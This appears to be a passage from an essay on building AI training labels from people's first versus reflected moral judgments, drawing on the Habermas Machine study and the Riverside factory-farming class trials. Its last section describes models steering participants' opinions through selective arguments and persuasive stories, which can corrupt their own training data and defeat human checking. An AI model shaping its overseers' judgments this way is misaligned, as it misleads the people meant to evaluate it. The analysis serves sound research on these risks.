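The *Habermas Machine* is an AI mediator built at Google DeepMind. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating in ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it in experiments with more than 5,700 people in Britain, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

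In groups of about five, participants privately wrote down their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted 16 possible group statements, and a reward model predicted how each participant would rank them. The system used these predictions to hold a simulated election and showed the group the winner. It repeated this process to give participants several statements to compare. Participants ranked these statements and criticized the top-ranked one, and the system wrote new versions based on their criticisms.

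Participants rated their own positions just before and just after the session. Within groups, the larger side's lead over the smaller grew by about eight percentage points on average, so groups became less divided. People who only read one another's opinions did not move closer together, so the mediated process seems to have contributed to the change.

Within an hour-long session, support in a representative sample of 200 people rose from 39% to 51% for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, and from 42% to 57% for encouraging national pride. The article reports no later ratings, so either majority may have disappeared by the following week.

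Tessler and colleagues trained their reward model on participants' rankings of group statements, not on their revised positions about asylum or national pride. The model learned to predict which statements people would endorse after writing down their own opinions and reading a summary of everyone's. Someone can endorse a statement as a fair summary and still disagree with half of it.

| Method | Participants | Main measures | Later follow-up reported | Model trained on the result |
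|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral graph elicitation | 500 Americans | Whether people felt represented and found the result fair | None | No |
| Reflective reward design | 30 people at a Canadian university | How well a language model predicted each person's verdicts | None | No, a language model read the conversations instead |
| Habermas Machine | Over 5,700 people in Britain | Ratings of statements, and positions before and after | None | Yes, to write statements that groups endorse |

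No one appears to have published a study comparing the behavior of two otherwise identical systems, one trained on first answers and the other on revised views. Relatively few researchers have even tested how well language models support deliberation, according to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, an essay published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute.

### How one class can change a label

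The Riverside trials show how much could depend on whether developers use first or revised answers. Suppose a developer asks students to choose between a reply that calls eating factory-farmed meat unethical and one that does not, and that students who agreed on the questionnaire that it is unethical choose the condemning reply, while everyone else, including the undecided, chooses the other. The table shows what the developer would record. The score gap is the condemning reply's score minus the other's, using the formula for reward models above. The last column gives the chance that most of a random panel of five students would condemn the practice.

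| Students | Agree | Majority label | Score gap | Five-person panel condemns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, before class | 37% | Not unethical | −0.53 | 27% |
| 2019, after class | 54% | Unethical | +0.16 | 57% |
| 2017, leader with least agreement | 27% | Not unethical | −0.99 | 13% |
| 2017, leader with most agreement | 59% | Unethical | +0.36 | 67% |

In 2019, one reading and one discussion flipped the majority answer. An AI system trained on the students' answers from a few days after class would therefore learn to prefer a different reply than one trained on their first answers. However, the new majority was only 54% of 518 students, with a margin of error of about four points, so the true figure among all such students could be almost exactly half.

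In the 2017 classes, the label also depended on who led the discussion, although part of the gap between leaders was probably due to chance. In 2019, Schwitzgebel and colleagues found no detectable difference between leaders. A developer should therefore not expect a new discussion leader to move agreement by 32 points, but relying on a single leader would still be unwise.

The wording of the question matters too. In 2019, the share of students who thought they should feel guilty about eating factory-farmed meat rose from 32% to 42%, and the share who planned to eat it at most once a week rose from 27% to 34%. Both groups were still minorities, so a developer who used the majority answer about guilt as a label would have recorded the same label before and after the class, even though many students had changed their answers.

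A majority label can also make similar effects look very different. In the 2017 trial, agreement was 43% after the meat discussions and 29% after the charity ones. The score gap differs by 0.61 between these groups, close to the 0.69 in 2019, but the majority label is "not unethical" for both groups. The class probably had about the same effect in both trials, but the label flipped only in 2019 because students started closer to 50% that year. A developer who keeps only the majority label, and not the percentages, will miss this similarity.

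### Four policies

A developer could train on people's first answers, which takes the least work and gives the least power to whoever chooses the reading or leads the discussion. Asking more people reduces the effect of ordinary wavering, but it does not correct mistakes that many people share. If half the students in a survey falsely believe that most chickens live outdoors, asking ten times as many students will only give a more precise estimate of what misinformed people think.

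Keeping the revised view gives people a chance to correct such mistakes, but it takes longer. At 15 minutes each, the length of the moral graph interview, 10,000 judgments would take 2,500 hours of participants' time. The developer also has to decide what people read and who leads the discussion. If she assigns only Rachels, she may mistake people's views after reading him for their considered views.

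A stricter policy keeps a revision only if it survives a delay and a good case for the other side. For the Riverside majority to stay reversed, at least 13 of the 17 points of change (about 76%) would have to last. It is unclear whether that much would last, since in persuasion trials the share that lasted ranged from almost none to all. Nobody has asked the Riverside students what they think after reading an equally good essay in defense of eating meat.

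People also drop out under this policy. About two-thirds of the participants in Horne's counterexample experiment did not return after just six hours. People willing to return after six months and read another essay may be unusually interested in the question.

Even among those who return, some people will fail a single retest because their answers normally vary somewhat, even though they have not changed their minds back. Asking them several times would help but would cost more.

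The developer must also decide what to record for people who fail the test. If she goes back to their first answers, she is trusting untested opinions. A student who was fine with eating meat, condemned it after class and was unsure by spring would be recorded as fine with eating meat. Dropping students like this one would leave only people with settled opinions, and some of those opinions are settled because the person has never examined a prejudice. The fairest version of the policy tests everyone the same way, including people who did not change their minds, and gives half of all participants the essays in the opposite order.

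The remaining option is to store both answers, along with how sure the person was, what she had read and how much time had passed. This loses the least information. If the essay turns out to contain a false claim, the developer can discount the revised views that relied on it without questioning everyone again. Blair and colleagues point to reward models that predict a range of scores instead of a single one. These models were designed to represent disagreement between people, but developers might be able to adapt them to represent the difference between one person's first and revised answers.

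When a user asks whether eating chicken is wrong, a system trained this way could say that people are divided and that many become more critical after hearing the case against factory farming. But if the user asks it to order lunch for a conference, it has to choose a menu. Someone must then decide how much the first and revised answers each count. Counting the Riverside students' two answers equally gives 45.5% agreement, so the label would be "not unethical." The revised answer would need about 76% of the weight to reverse that label. Storing both answers postpones this decision, and a developer might later make it in a line of code that nobody outside the company sees.

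For controversial questions, storing both the first and revised answers is still the best of the four policies, because the developer can apply any of the others later. Asking people twice is harder to justify when nearly everyone agrees, since people seldom change their answers to such questions.

### When the model shapes its own training data

In all three reflection methods, a language model helped people reach the views that the researchers recorded. GPT-4 wrote the stories about growing wiser, GPT-3.5 suggested what respect might mean, and the Habermas Machine wrote the statements that groups discussed. If a developer trains a system on views it helped form, the system can learn from its own influence.

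Suppose the public is evenly split on a question, and two developers survey different samples. By chance, the first finds that 52% agree and the second finds 48%. Each trains a model that argues for the majority view in its sample, and a conversation with either model moves opinion ten points toward the model's side. The developers then ask new groups of people to discuss the question with their models before answering. The first now finds 60% agreement and the second finds 40%. The models' arguments have magnified a sampling error, but both developers will think that reflection has confirmed their first result.

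Ten points is realistic, since the AI in the British trial moved opinions by almost 13 points right after the conversation. Real models may be more balanced than the ones in this example, but a model can influence people without taking a side, for instance by mentioning some considerations and leaving out others.

Tessler and colleagues trained their system over several rounds on earlier participants' writing and their ratings of earlier statements. They also checked whether the system was steering people. In the representative sample, groups whose statements leaned toward agreement with a proposal were not significantly more likely to move that way. This is somewhat reassuring, but the estimated effect was positive and imprecise, so the check could have missed a modest influence. The check also measured only how far the statements leaned to one side, not which arguments they included.

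Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a system much more intelligent than people could add new values to a moral graph and let humans check whether they are improvements. Their evidence that people can check this comes from the participants who judged GPT-4's stories. But those stories were meant to make each change look wise, and a more capable system would presumably be better at writing them. People might approve its proposals because they are good or only because the stories are persuasive, and a vote taken straight after reading would look the same either way.

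A developer can reduce the problem by having a different model, or a person, lead the discussion, and by randomizing which side the leader presents first. She can also keep a comparison group that answers without discussion. The model is probably causing the drift if the views of people who talked with it move further from the comparison group's in every round of training, and the views of people who read balanced essays do not move in the same way.

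Such a comparison becomes harder as more people use AI systems in everyday life. If a student asked a chatbot about factory farming last month, her first answer on a survey already reflects what it told her, even if the developer offers her no argument. Developers who want judgments that no model has influenced may have to rely partly on old surveys, which lack questions that nobody had thought of at the time.
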